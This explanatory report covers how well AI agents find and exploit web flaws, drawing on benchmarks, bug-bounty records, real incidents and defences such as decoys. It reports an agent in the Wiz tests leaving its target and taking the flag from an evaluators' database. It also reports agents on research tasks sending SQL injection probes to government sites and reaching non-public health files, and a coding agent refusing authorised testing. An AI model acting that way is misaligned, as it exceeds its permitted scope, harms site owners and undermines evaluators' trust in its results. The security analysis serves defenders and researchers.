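Access to source code raises an agent's score above what an outsider could achieve. Knowing where to look also raises it, and AXE's results give a rough idea of how much. On the same 40 targets with the same model, knowing the location raised the single-attempt rate from 7.5 to 25 per cent. A simpler single agent given the location scored 15 per cent, so the information helped even without AXE's design.

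Whether a test should include source code depends on whose situation it is meant to represent. The bookshop's owner can give a tester the code, so a test with source code is realistic for the owner. The same test exaggerates the threat from a stranger who has only the shop's address. The difference is smaller for open-source products, because the stranger can download the code too.

### The choice of targets

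Benchmark designers have to choose targets that someone can exploit, since otherwise they could not check the grader. Both Zhu et al. and Luo et al. left out CVEs they could not reproduce. This probably raises agents' scores, because a flaw that researchers can reproduce in a day or two is likely to be easier than one they had to give up on. Choosing critical flaws may also raise agents' scores, since severity ratings partly measure how easy a flaw is to exploit.

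In a talk on *CVE-Bench*, Daniel Kang said that the choice of vulnerabilities can change the result dramatically. As evidence, he compared a zero-day success rate of about 10 per cent on the new targets with about 60 per cent on an earlier set. GPT-4 exploited 11 of 15 vulnerabilities in a 2024 study, but these were on small websites that the researchers had built for the purpose, so that result is still harder to compare with CVE-Bench.

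Every target in these tests also has at least one flaw, so an agent loses no points for false positives and has good reason to keep trying after ten failures. On a safe parameter, those extra attempts would only waste requests.

### Limits that lower the score

Budget limits have the opposite effect. CVE-Bench stopped its agents after 30 steps, and Milner and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure once the model had cost $3, even though they were testing some of the strongest models available in 2026. An attacker who expected to profit from the bookshop's customer records could afford to spend far more.

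## Results on live applications

Results from live applications like the bookshop have to show whether agents find real flaws, how often they find one per target, and whether they stay within the scope the owner has set. Good evidence on one of these questions is often no evidence on the others.

### Grading a live result

It matters who ran a test, because a vendor that tests its own agent can choose which results to publish. The number of targets matters too, since finding five flaws in ten targets is a very different result from finding five in ten thousand. Someone other than the agent has to confirm the findings. A person who picks the targets, supplies a login or discards weak reports has done part of the agent's work.

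Three authorised tests of models from 2025 differ on all of these points. In *The Road to Top 1*, XBOW, which published the 104 web challenges, describes its own agent's record in bug bounty programmes. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on the network of a large research university. *AI Agents vs Humans*, from the cloud security company Wiz, covers ten web challenges that Wiz built with the testing company Irregular and modelled on real incidents.

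| Source | Who ran the test | Targets | Who judged the findings | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW | The agent's vendor | Number not published | Owners of the bounty programmes | Staff helped to select targets and reviewed every report |
| Lin and colleagues | The developers of the best agent | About 8,000 machines on one network | The researchers, with the university's IT staff | A researcher watched throughout and could stop the agent |
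| Wiz | Two security companies | Ten prepared challenges | Flags | Staff chose and set up each target |

The Wiz challenges are laboratory copies rather than live applications. They are relevant here because the same models also worked on a wider, less prepared scope, and Wiz describes one investigation of a real server.

### Flaws that owners accepted

XBOW's agent competed on HackerOne, the bug bounty platform, without source code or inside knowledge of the targets. In 2025 it reached first place on the platform's US leaderboard, competing with thousands of human researchers. The company counts nearly 1,060 reports. Its breakdown by outcome adds up to 1,044:

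| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (acknowledged, mostly by programmes that went no further) | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Programme owners had decided on 886 of these reports and accepted 433, or 49 per cent, as new flaws. A duplicate usually describes a real flaw that somebody else reported first, and including duplicates raises the share to 72 per cent. This is good evidence that the agent finds real flaws in live applications, because the owners had no reason to favour XBOW. The company lists SQL injection among the types of flaw but doesn't say how many reports concerned it.

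XBOW also claims that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable security issue, but its own table of outcomes lists 245 reports as informative or not applicable. The company says many of the informative reports came from programmes with special rules, such as excluding flaws in third-party software. This is a fair defence of some reports, but it does not mean that the owners confirmed the flaws they had excluded.

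XBOW states that owners rated 54 of its submissions over 90 days as critical, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low, a total of 885. Excluding informative and inapplicable reports, XBOW made at most 815 submissions in total, so at least 70 of the rated reports must have been ones that the owners did not treat as vulnerabilities.

People did more than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests. Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, told CyberScoop that a person has to give the system an address to start from and may add details such as login credentials (CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting*). He said the system works alone after that, but XBOW's security team reviewed each report before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. The company doesn't reveal how many reports the team held back, so the 28 per cent of decided reports that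 were informative or not applicable is an error rate for the agent and its reviewers together, and the agent alone may have done worse.

XBOW's automatic checks, called validators, had already removed many false positives by then. To check a cross-site scripting report, for example, a browser visits the page and confirms that the injected script runs. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who works on XBOW's agent, credits its success to checks like this, which don't rely on a language model's opinion (NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*). According to XBOW, however, a language model does some of the validating. NYU's total also differs from XBOW's. It is 285 vulnerabilities, which may be an earlier or narrower count.

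First place on HackerOne's leaderboard says little about how well an agent would test a single application such as the bookshop. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne awards points for the number and complexity of the bugs a researcher reports, so a participant gains by trying more targets and loses nothing when it finds no bugs. An agent that finds one flaw in 1 per cent of 10,000 applications has 100 flaws. A careful person who finds one in half of 20 applications has ten, and would rank far lower despite being a much better tester of any given application. The agent's rank does show that it produces many acceptable reports, which is a real achievement.

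### Agents and professionals on one network

Lin and colleagues, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI, gave people and agents the same target, a university's computer science network with about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, five of which were accessible only from inside. Each participant had an ordinary student account. Ten security professionals received $2,000 each and agreed to work for at least ten hours.

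The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents and writes instructions for each one, much as PenForge's coordinator does. A separate module checks whether a finding is relevant and reproducible before ARTEMIS submits it. ARTEMIS works in sessions, summarising its progress at the end of each and resuming from the summary. This let it run for 16 hours, though the comparison uses only the first ten.

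Lin and colleagues tested two versions of ARTEMIS, one that ran entirely on GPT-5 and one that used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. The published percentages give these counts:

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Place among 15 by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, total | 71 | 69 | 1 to 13 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
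| Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 15 |

Three more systems found nothing. Incalmo stalled during early reconnaissance, and Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) and MAPTA refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same models without refusals, so a model that refuses a task in one system may accept it in another.

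ARTEMIS's second place does not depend much on how the findings are scored. The team that designed ARTEMIS also designed the score, which combines severity with technical complexity. The better version of ARTEMIS would still have come second on severity alone, and third on the number of valid findings, behind two professionals with 13 each. However, the test covered one network and ten people, so a different group of professionals could easily have moved ARTEMIS several places. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical tests.

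About 97 per cent of the professionals' submissions were valid, against 68 per cent for the two versions of ARTEMIS together. One of ARTEMIS's false positives resembles the stale login on the bookshop site. The agent tried some default passwords, received responses with a status code of 200, and reported that it had logged in. The server had rejected the passwords and sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen.

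None of the professionals broke into an old server-management page. They gave up when modern browsers would not load it. ARTEMIS sends its requests from a command line, and both versions exploited the flaw in the page.

The cost comparison in the study's abstract is more favorable to ARTEMIS than the detailed results are. The abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain" versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the researcher who watched the agent at all times or the IT employee who monitored the network.

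Lin and colleagues had support from a Stanford institute and an unrestricted gift from OpenAI, whose model powers the cheaper version. The conditions helped every tester because the IT staff knew about the exercise and manually approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The study therefore can't show how long an agent could keep operating on a defended network. Most of the 8,000 machines were not web applications like the bookshop, so the results are evidence about network testing that includes some web testing.

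### What the agents overlooked

Professionals found a SQL injection on the university network that exposed users' login details, but ARTEMIS missed it. Lin and colleagues tested whether ARTEMIS could find it at all by giving the GPT-5 version further attempts, with five levels of hint and up to two hours for each. It found the flaw only with the strongest hints. When it had only the machine's address, it submitted three other findings but not the SQL injection.

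The researchers ran the same trial on three other flaws that ARTEMIS had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They conclude that the agent struggles to recognise a promising pattern but can carry out the attack once it does. The SQL injection result fits this, but it is a single success. Each hint level had only one run, and for one of the other flaws the agent succeeded with the least information and failed with the most, so chance clearly played a part.

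ARTEMIS missed some vulnerabilities because it tended to report whatever it found first and then move on. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-access page. ARTEMIS examined the same page but reported only two minor configuration errors before moving on. The page needed mouse clicks, which ARTEMIS handled badly, but Lin and colleagues also noticed that the best professionals were more inclined to investigate further after a first finding.

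The agents in the Wiz tests showed a related weakness in searching for endpoints. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same nine of the ten challenges, which covered flaws such as an exposed database, a faulty login and cross-site scripting, but not SQL injection. The agents were often quick. One recognised the software behind a site from the layout of its error page and reached the flag in six steps. Another read a site's published interface description and got past the login in 23 steps.

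Yet in some runs the models failed a challenge that an experienced tester would solve almost immediately, in which a folder of uploaded files was open to anyone. The agents had ordinary tools for guessing addresses but wrote their own scripts and word lists instead. Hughes's warning about agents that rebuild mature tools applies here. If the list omitted the folder's name, the agents turned to elaborate attacks on other parts of the site. The one challenge that no model solved required searching public code repositories for leaked passwords, but the agents kept attacking the site itself.

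Wiz saw something similar while investigating how an intruder had got into a real server. Its staff gave an agent about five directories from an initial search. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, all around those directories, and found nothing. A human investigator then tried a much longer list of likely addresses and, in about five minutes, found an administration page that still had its default password.

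The contrast between the human and the agent is smaller than it looks, because the human had watched the agent fail and so knew that those directories were a dead end, and nobody gave the agent the longer list. But an agent that assumes its starting information is complete is a risk in any real test, because clients usually leave things out when they describe their application. The bookshop's owner, for example, would probably not think to mention `/old-search`.

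### How often per target

The number of vulnerable applications an agent finds in a live test depends on how common flaws are as well as on how good the agent is. The test can't separate the two unless somebody else has examined the same targets. For example, an agent that finds flaws in five of 100 shops has missed no vulnerable shops if only those five have flaws, but 90 per cent of them if 50 do.

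XBOW has not published how many applications its agent tested, so the number of accepted reports per application is unknown. HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, and XBOW used signals such as login forms, protective software and the number of reachable endpoints to pick out the most promising ones. The 433 accepted reports would average 0.43 per application if the agent tested 1,000 applications, but less than 0.01 if it tested 50,000. Because the company selected its targets, neither rate would apply to an application picked at random. In the 2024 trial, where the number of targets is known, GPT-4 found one minor flaw across about 50 live websites, but that model is long out of date.

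Lin and colleagues come closest to a usable reference list of flaws, because so many testers examined one network. The ten professionals together found 49 different valid flaws, and none found more than 13 (27 per cent) alone. The better version of ARTEMIS found nine, which is at most 18 per cent of the professionals' list, since some of the nine may not be on it. The network presumably had more than 49 flaws, so both percentages overstate the share of its flaws found.

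Every tester missed most of the flaws on that network. Two flaws appeared in most of the professionals' reports, while most of the others were each found by one or two people. An owner who has paid for one test would probably benefit from a second by almost anyone, including an agent, as long as the second tester doesn't follow the same route as the first.

The Wiz results give a cost per success, but the models were given the target. In six of the nine solved challenges, a success cost less than $1 on average, including failed runs. In the other three, it cost between $1 and $10, with models succeeding in 30 to 60 per cent of runs at roughly $2 per run. The flaws on which the challenges were based had earned bounties of up to $27,500.

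Those figures assume that someone already knows which site is vulnerable. Suppose one site in 1,000 has a flaw of this kind and the agent finds it half the time. Testing all 1,000 sites once costs $2,000 and has an even chance of success, so each success costs about $4,000 on average, compared with $4 when the vulnerable site is already known. Searching would still be profitable for a flaw worth $20,000 but not for one worth $3,000.

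Wiz's wider test, though small, supports the direction of this calculation. When an agent had to search the whole domain that hosted the challenges, it no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped between sites and tested each one superficially, whereas the human tester narrowed the search when something looked interesting. The domain contained ten sites, each with a planted flaw, which is far more favourable than anything an agent would meet on the open web.

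### Whether agents stay within scope

An agent that is excellent at finding flaws is still unusable if it attacks systems the client doesn't own. Separate evidence on whether agents avoid this is less reassuring than the results above.

In the ARTEMIS study, Lin and colleagues saw no agent go outside the approved parts of the network or do anything unsafe. They defined unsafe actions in advance, including account lockouts, service outages and permanent damage to data. They could stop an agent by ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection, but never had to. The study covered only one network, however, and an agent with 8,000 permitted targets has little reason to go outside them.

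A bounty programme once removed XBOW because the programme's rules didn't allow automatic scanners. These programmes publish their rules as prose, and the company used language models and some manual work to convert them into a form its system could follow. The agent may have behaved just as its operators intended, but the rules had been misinterpreted.

In the Wiz tests, one agent left its target. After running out of attacks to try on the website, it examined the machine it was running on and found a database that the evaluators had left open by mistake. The database held information about the running agents, including the flag, which the agent submitted. Wiz and Irregular then fixed the mistake. On a live job, the equivalent would be an agent that fails to break into the bookshop and tries to break into its hosting company instead.

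In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 evaluation attempts, according to a paper that Willison quotes. At most 16 per cent of the attempts therefore involved such action. Some of the actions targeted real people and organisations, but none succeeded, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. It is unsure how far the model understood that the people were real. The attempts covered only two challenges, so the rate may be quite different on others.

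All of these agents had instructions to attack something. In September, Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab in San Francisco, published stranger cases in which the agents apparently had no such instructions.

### Attacks during ordinary research tasks

On 17 June 2026, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes statistics on schools. According to *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, Transluce, 30 September 2026), the requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark that tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, and the agents seem to have been trying to answer it. The question is which of four states had the most school counsellors for each pupil reported as a victim of racial harassment or bullying.

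One of those requests was a failed SQL injection attempt, in which an agent added an always-true condition to the parameter that selects a state. Requests in the preceding 40 seconds had other odd values in that parameter, such as numbers that match no state, an empty value and two states at once. This resembles the early part of a tester's routine, but also a clumsy attempt to get several states' figures in one request. Cable and colleagues say they can't tell the purpose without the agents' own reasoning.

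In the second case, agents sent 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June, apparently to find divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests carried attack content, and all of these apparently failed. Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* lists SQL injection, cross-site scripting and attempts to switch on a debugging mode among the techniques.

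Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics are consistent with activity from around the same time that they do attribute to the company. On the US site, more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI, but anyone sending a request can choose its tag.

OpenAI told reporters that it was aware of reports of its models trying to access publicly available information on Canadian government websites. It was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing, according to LBC's *Rogue AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website*. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents interacted with several US government sites in unexpected ways, but says it found no evidence that they reached non-public information or compromised a system, according to Khaama Press.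 The Department of Education said it had observed no impact on its services. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said there was no indication that anyone had compromised government systems.

An earlier Transluce report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes three more cases from May and June, in which agents probed the University of New Mexico's digital library, a US data service called Data USA, and an Australian public health institute. The researchers link the Data USA and Australian cases to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. Agents sent seven probes to the library, including SQL injection, and 12 exploit attempts to Data USA (Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*). None of the attempts appears to have worked, but the researchers relied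 on incomplete public records and can't exclude successes elsewhere.

These failures are weak evidence about what the agents could do. An agent that sends one probe, seven, or 13 of mixed kinds has hardly tested a site, since sqlmap can need about 100 requests to confirm one flaw. No one knows whether the sites had any flaws, either.

The attempts are better evidence about whether agents stay within scope. In the cases from the earlier report, the agents turned to attacks after ordinary requests had failed, much as the Wiz agent targeted the evaluators' database after running out of ideas. An instruction to stay on the bookshop's site would not have covered these agents, because nobody had thought of them as security agents. Website operators can also easily miss attack content, which made up 1.4 per cent of the recorded Canadian requests and about one in 200,000 on the US site.

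On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicine reached public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, according to CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) and Mint. OpenAI notified the Australian authorities on 10 September and says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government now intends to make such notifications compulsory.

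### How much people directed real attacks

Criminals and state-backed groups don't publish their methods, so the record of deliberate misuse comes from AI companies, security firms and victims, who each see only part of it. An AI company can examine what its customers asked its model to do, but may not know what happened inside the victims' networks. A security firm sees the traces an intruder left, but has to infer which came from a model.

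In the best-known case, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into several (Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025)). The same tool refused Lin and colleagues' authorised task. Unusually, the number of targets is known, but "several" is vague. If it means three to six, the attackers succeeded against 10 to 20 per cent of their targets, which people had presumably chosen with care.

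The agent sometimes invented results or presented public information as a discovery, and Anthropic concluded that the human attackers had to validate everything it claimed (The Blaze's *Unprecedented AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting sophisticated cyberattack*). False positives therefore take up attackers' time as well as maintainers'. But an attacker can often test a stolen password at once and loses little if it fails, while a maintainer has to work out whether a reported flaw exists.

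In July 2026, intruders used AI agents against Taiwanese government systems, but accounts differ on how much humans controlled the attack. Dream, an Israeli security firm, says the agents planned the intrusion, corrected their own mistakes and adapted with minimal human steering. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which investigated the attack, calls it a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents (SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*). CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* uses a more cautious term than SecureWorld's "fully autonomous".

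Dream's and the ministry's descriptions could both be accurate for different parts of the operation, if people gained the first foothold and the agents then worked alone for several days. The ministry's description deserves more weight on how people and agents divided the work overall, because the ministry had access to the affected agencies and Dream has a commercial interest in the attack being a new kind of threat.

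The sources agree more on the attack's scale. CPO Magazine's *Autonomous AI Cyber Attack on Taiwan Linked to Suspected Chinese Hackers* reports that eight agents cracked 85 accounts, and that nobody has formally attributed the attack, although the evidence points to hackers based in China. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, from Tenable, another security vendor, adds that the agents mapped 21 connected systems and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. These figures don't show how many web applications the agents attacked or whether they used SQL injection, so the case is better evidence of speed inside a network than of skill at web exploitation.

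The attackers in Taiwan used open-source models, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic could investigate the 2025 campaign because those attackers used its service. When a group runs an open model on its own machines, no AI company has a record of the requests, and only the victims are likely to notice the attack.

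## What makes an application harder to exploit automatically

The bookshop's owner can interrupt an automated attack at several points, from the agent's first search for endpoints to the copying of customer records. Some defences remove a flaw, while others make it harder to find, slower to exploit or less damaging.

| Defence | What it interrupts | Does the flaw remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting unused pages such as `/old-search` | Endpoint enumeration | No, it goes with the page |
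| Parameterised queries | SQL injection | No |
| Ownership checks on every record | Access to other customers' orders | No |
| Restricted database accounts | What an attacker can read or change | Yes |
| Uniform error pages | Feedback to the agent | Yes |
| Rate limits | Inference over many requests | Yes |
| Web application firewall | Suspicious requests before they reach the application | Yes |
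| Logging with alerts | Repeated testing that nobody notices | Yes |

### Defences that remove the flaw

Even a very capable agent can't inject SQL through a parameterised query, but parameterising one query doesn't protect the others. If the programmer fixes the search page and forgets `/old-search`, the old page stays vulnerable.

The shop's code can protect the `sort` parameter, which a parameterised query can't, by comparing the customer's word with a short list of permitted columns and putting its own text into the query. The customer's text then never reaches the database. OWASP's *A03:2021* (2021) notes that escaping, which marks special characters as ordinary text, doesn't work for table and column names. It also warns that a parameterised call to a stored procedure, a program kept inside the database, is still unsafe if the procedure joins its inputs into a new query.

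OWASP recommends checking input but doesn't consider it a complete defence against SQL injection, because many applications have to accept special characters. If an application rejected apostrophes, for example, nobody could search for O'Brien.

None of this protects Ben's order from Ann, because her request contains a properly formatted reference and a parameterised query will correctly fetch the matching order. The shop also has to check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer at every endpoint that handles orders.

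### Defences that limit or slow an attack

The bookshop's search page only needs to read the `books` table. If it connects through a database account with no other rights, an attacker who exploits the search can read only the catalogue, which is already public. If every page shares one powerful account, the same flaw exposes every customer's data. Separate accounts take more work to maintain, and a flaw in the order page would still expose orders, since that page has to read them.

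Uniform error pages deprive an attacking agent of the most informative kind of feedback, the database's own error messages. The owner loses little, because the shop can write those messages to a private log and show the customer a general apology.

Rate limits help most when an attacker has to extract data through yes/no answers. Suppose the shop allows each visitor 500 requests an hour. Extracting one 32-character value takes up to 224 requests, which fits within an hour's limit. Extracting such a value for each of 1,000 customers takes up to 224,000 requests, or nearly 19 days. But if the vulnerable page displays the query's results, an attacker may get all 1,000 values in one response, and the limit doesn't help.

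Testing the shop's ten parameters leaves about 1,000 entries in its logs, many of them with strange values for the same parameter within a few minutes, whereas a customer called O'Brien leaves one. The pattern is easy to recognise if the logs are monitored. According to OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), logging without alerts is of minimal value for identifying incidents. The response also has to be quick, since 224 requests at one a second take less than four minutes. The laboratory application described in *Optional Traps* (2026) automatically ends a client's session if the client uses a planted fake key or touches decoys 12 times.

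### Measured effects on agents

Few tests have pitted agents against defended applications. The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that its simulated networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that agents are not penalized for setting off alerts. Most other benchmarks have the same limitations.

The three hardest challenges in *PACEbench* each place a vulnerable web application behind a different up-to-date open-source firewall. Seven models had five attempts at each challenge, and none succeeded. The best model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result may not hold for models from late 2026.

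Studies of firewalls more often measure how many requests are blocked than whether an agent's attack fails. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) tested ModSecurity, a widely used open-source firewall, with OWASP's standard rules. The firewall flagged 113 of 117 attack requests, but also 15 of 75 ordinary requests and 45 of 57 that only resembled attacks. The test cases were not a sample of real traffic, so the share of ordinary requests flagged at the bookshop may differ. A firewall still needs tuning before it can safely block requests on a live shop.

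Firewalls do worse when the request looks normal, like Ann's request for Ben's order. In *BACGUARD* (2026), ModSecurity stopped 40 per cent of access-control attacks on a practice application and broke 25 per cent of legitimate requests. A purpose-built defence that combined fixed checks with AI agents stopped all the attacks and broke no legitimate requests. However, the 150 attacks were five scenarios repeated 30 times, so the firewall could have scored 40 per cent by stopping the same two scenarios every time.

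Decoys combined with an isolated copy of the application have the strongest measured effect on agents. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 read each application's source code, predict which endpoints an attacker would target, and plan fake pages and credentials. During an attack, an ordinary program watched the traffic. If a client touched a decoy or sent attack content to a predicted endpoint, the program sent all of that client's later requests to the copy.

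There were two attackers. One was Claude Opus 4.8 itself. The other was ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. It ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These are the numbers of valid runs in which the attacker compromised the real application:

| Attacker | Targets | No defence | Decoys and isolated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
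| ARTEX | CVE-Bench | 20 of 38 | 0 of 31 |
| ARTEX | 20 newer test applications | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The flaws were still exploitable, and ARTEX exploited the isolated copy on 14 of the CVE-Bench targets and 12 of the new ones. The real applications were protected because the program usually identified ARTEX early, after a median of five or six requests. It sometimes did this without predicting the right endpoint. Claude's plans named the vulnerable code in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench applications, and in several runs the program caught ARTEX because ARTEX had tried something else first.

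Roh and colleagues did not test blocking each attacker as soon as the program identified it. Blocking might have protected the applications just as well, which would make the copy unnecessary. But the copy also wastes the attacker's time. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs against the decoys, so its operator would have received false positives created by the defender.

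The decoys could also harm customers if the program classified them as attackers by mistake. In 117 runs it never did this to a harmless crawler, but the crawler only followed links and didn't log in, search or buy anything. The program also never returns a client from a decoy to the real application, so a misclassified bookshop customer would keep placing orders in the decoy shop.

Decoys are less effective when the agent can still reach the real flaw. *AgentTrap* (2026) placed a deceptive endpoint beside one with a genuine SQL injection flaw, and agents' success rate fell only from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent. *AgentSnare* (2026) tested 13 fixed decoys and found that most diverted agents only briefly, if at all. The system it proposes builds a decoy machine during the attack. Roh and colleagues report that agents given three attempts at each of 15 CVE-Bench tasks never exploited the real target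 while that system was running.

*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested a later stage of attack, when an attacker has broken into a machine and tries to keep access to it. Switching on the platforms' own security controls cut agents' success rates by 13 to 30 percentage points, to between 5.5 and 13.3 per cent. The agents often mistook a policy refusal for an ordinary error and kept trying variations. The controls gave no hint of what would have been allowed, which also lends some support to using uninformative error pages. None of these studies isolated the effect of error pages, rate limits or restricted database accounts on web exploitation, although CVE-Bench would be suitable for measuring this.

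### Theori's study of AI-written applications

SQL injection would be rare if programmers used parameterised queries everywhere, and applications written by AI coding agents seem close to that point. In July 2026 the security company Theori published Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, a study of 28 such applications. Xint is Theori's automated testing product, so the company profits if readers worry about AI-written code.

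Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built 27 small applications from scratch, either link shorteners or message boards. The remaining application was Gnuboard7, a content management system that AI had rewritten from older software to make it more secure. Xint's scans produced 8,827 raw detections. Theori removed duplicates, which left 513 distinct findings, then checked those and removed another 79, leaving 434. Nearly all the discarded detections were duplicates, so the total reduction is a poor measure of false positives.

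Theori's charts give these totals:

| Type of flaw | 27 new applications | Rewritten system |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) |
| Access control | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) |
| Injection of scripts, commands or other output | 3 (2%) | 41 (17%) |
| Everything else | 100 (51%) | 109 (46%) |
| Total | 196 | 238 |

Resource exhaustion was the most common flaw overall, at 21 per cent of findings. It includes missing rate limits and pages that return unlimited records, which let an attacker overload the server or run up its costs.

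Theori had expected many injection flaws but reports very few, because the models used parameterised queries without being asked. The table supports this for the new applications but not for the rewritten system, where about one in six findings was an injection flaw of some kind. The study has no separate category for SQL injection, so its exact share is unknown.

Theori concludes that access control gets worse as applications grow. Access control problems rise from 11 per cent of the total in small applications to 28 per cent in the "large" group, but part of that rise occurs because resource exhaustion makes up so much of the total for small applications. Without resource exhaustion, the shares are 18 and 31 per cent. The difference is still substantial, but the "large" group is a single application with a long history.

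In Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, offers the plausible explanation that well-documented flaws tend to be simple and a model needs little context to recognise or repair them. SQL injection is often visible in one line, but to set a sensible rate limit, the model has to know how many requests the service should expect, which may not be in the code.

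Theori describes the findings in one place as proven with working demonstrations, but states in its caveats that it checked them against the code and did not run them as live exploits. The study included no human-written applications for comparison, so it can't show whether AI writes safer code than people do.

Other companies that sell security products or testing report a similar pattern. CYPFER's *I'm Fast, Very Fast* reports that injection is less common in AI-written applications than in traditional ones, and that missing rate limits are a constant finding. A separate vendor study of three coding agents found that broken access control was the most widespread flaw (Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*).

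### How common SQL injection still is

Official data for software as a whole is less reassuring. SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. MITRE, a non-profit, maintains this list, which ranks types of flaw by how often they appear in the CVE catalogue and how severe they are. The number of new CVEs for SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 in a year, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025).

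That rise doesn't show that programmers are making the mistake more often, because the catalogue as a whole grew and changes in how organisations label their entries also affected the counts. A rise can also mean that more people are looking for flaws. A flaw in little-used software counts as one CVE, just like a flaw in software that thousands of companies use. For example, one 2026 entry in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, concerns version 1.0 of a small program for managing a car showroom, which few businesses may ever have installed.

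OWASP's list is based on tests of more than 2.8 million applications. Injection fell from third place in 2021 to fifth in 2025, although it still has more CVEs than any other category. OWASP describes SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact. Broken access control ranks first, as it did in 2021. Its top ranking is consistent with what Theori and the other vendors found in AI-written code.

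SQL injection is less prominent among flaws that attackers are known to have used. The US agency CISA catalogues these flaws, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* analyses 182 entries from June 2024 to June 2025. SQL injection isn't in the top ten. MITRE's Top 25 page links it to four exploited CVEs, compared with 20 for operating system command injection. MITRE suggests that attackers may prefer flaws that let them run code, and that scanners may find some types of flaw more easily. Exploitation of some flaws is also harder to detect. The catalogue only covers CVEs, so an attack through the bookshop's own search code would not appear in it.

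The total number of SQL injection flaws can stay almost the same even when new code contains few of them, because old applications stay in use for years. Suppose 5 per cent of 10,000 old applications have the flaw, which makes 500. Developers then add 2,000 applications, and 0.5 per cent of those have it, which adds ten. The vulnerable share falls from 5 to about 4.3 per cent, but the number of vulnerable applications rises to 510. That number falls only if owners repair or retire old applications faster than new flaws appear. The bookshop's `/old-search` is the same problem on a small scale, since adding a secure search page does not repair the one it replaced.

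Newer, maintained software can also have SQL injection flaws. In February 2026, GCVE listed a critical one in FacturaScripts, an open-source business program. The flaw is in the part of a query that sets the sort order, and the bookshop's `sort` parameter has the same weakness.

### Using agents before release

An owner can run the same kind of agent before an attacker does. The owner has the source code, can supply accounts and can build a copy of the application that the agent can safely damage. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several advanced models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of its own research platform, used to test changes before release. They found and fixed several errors, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

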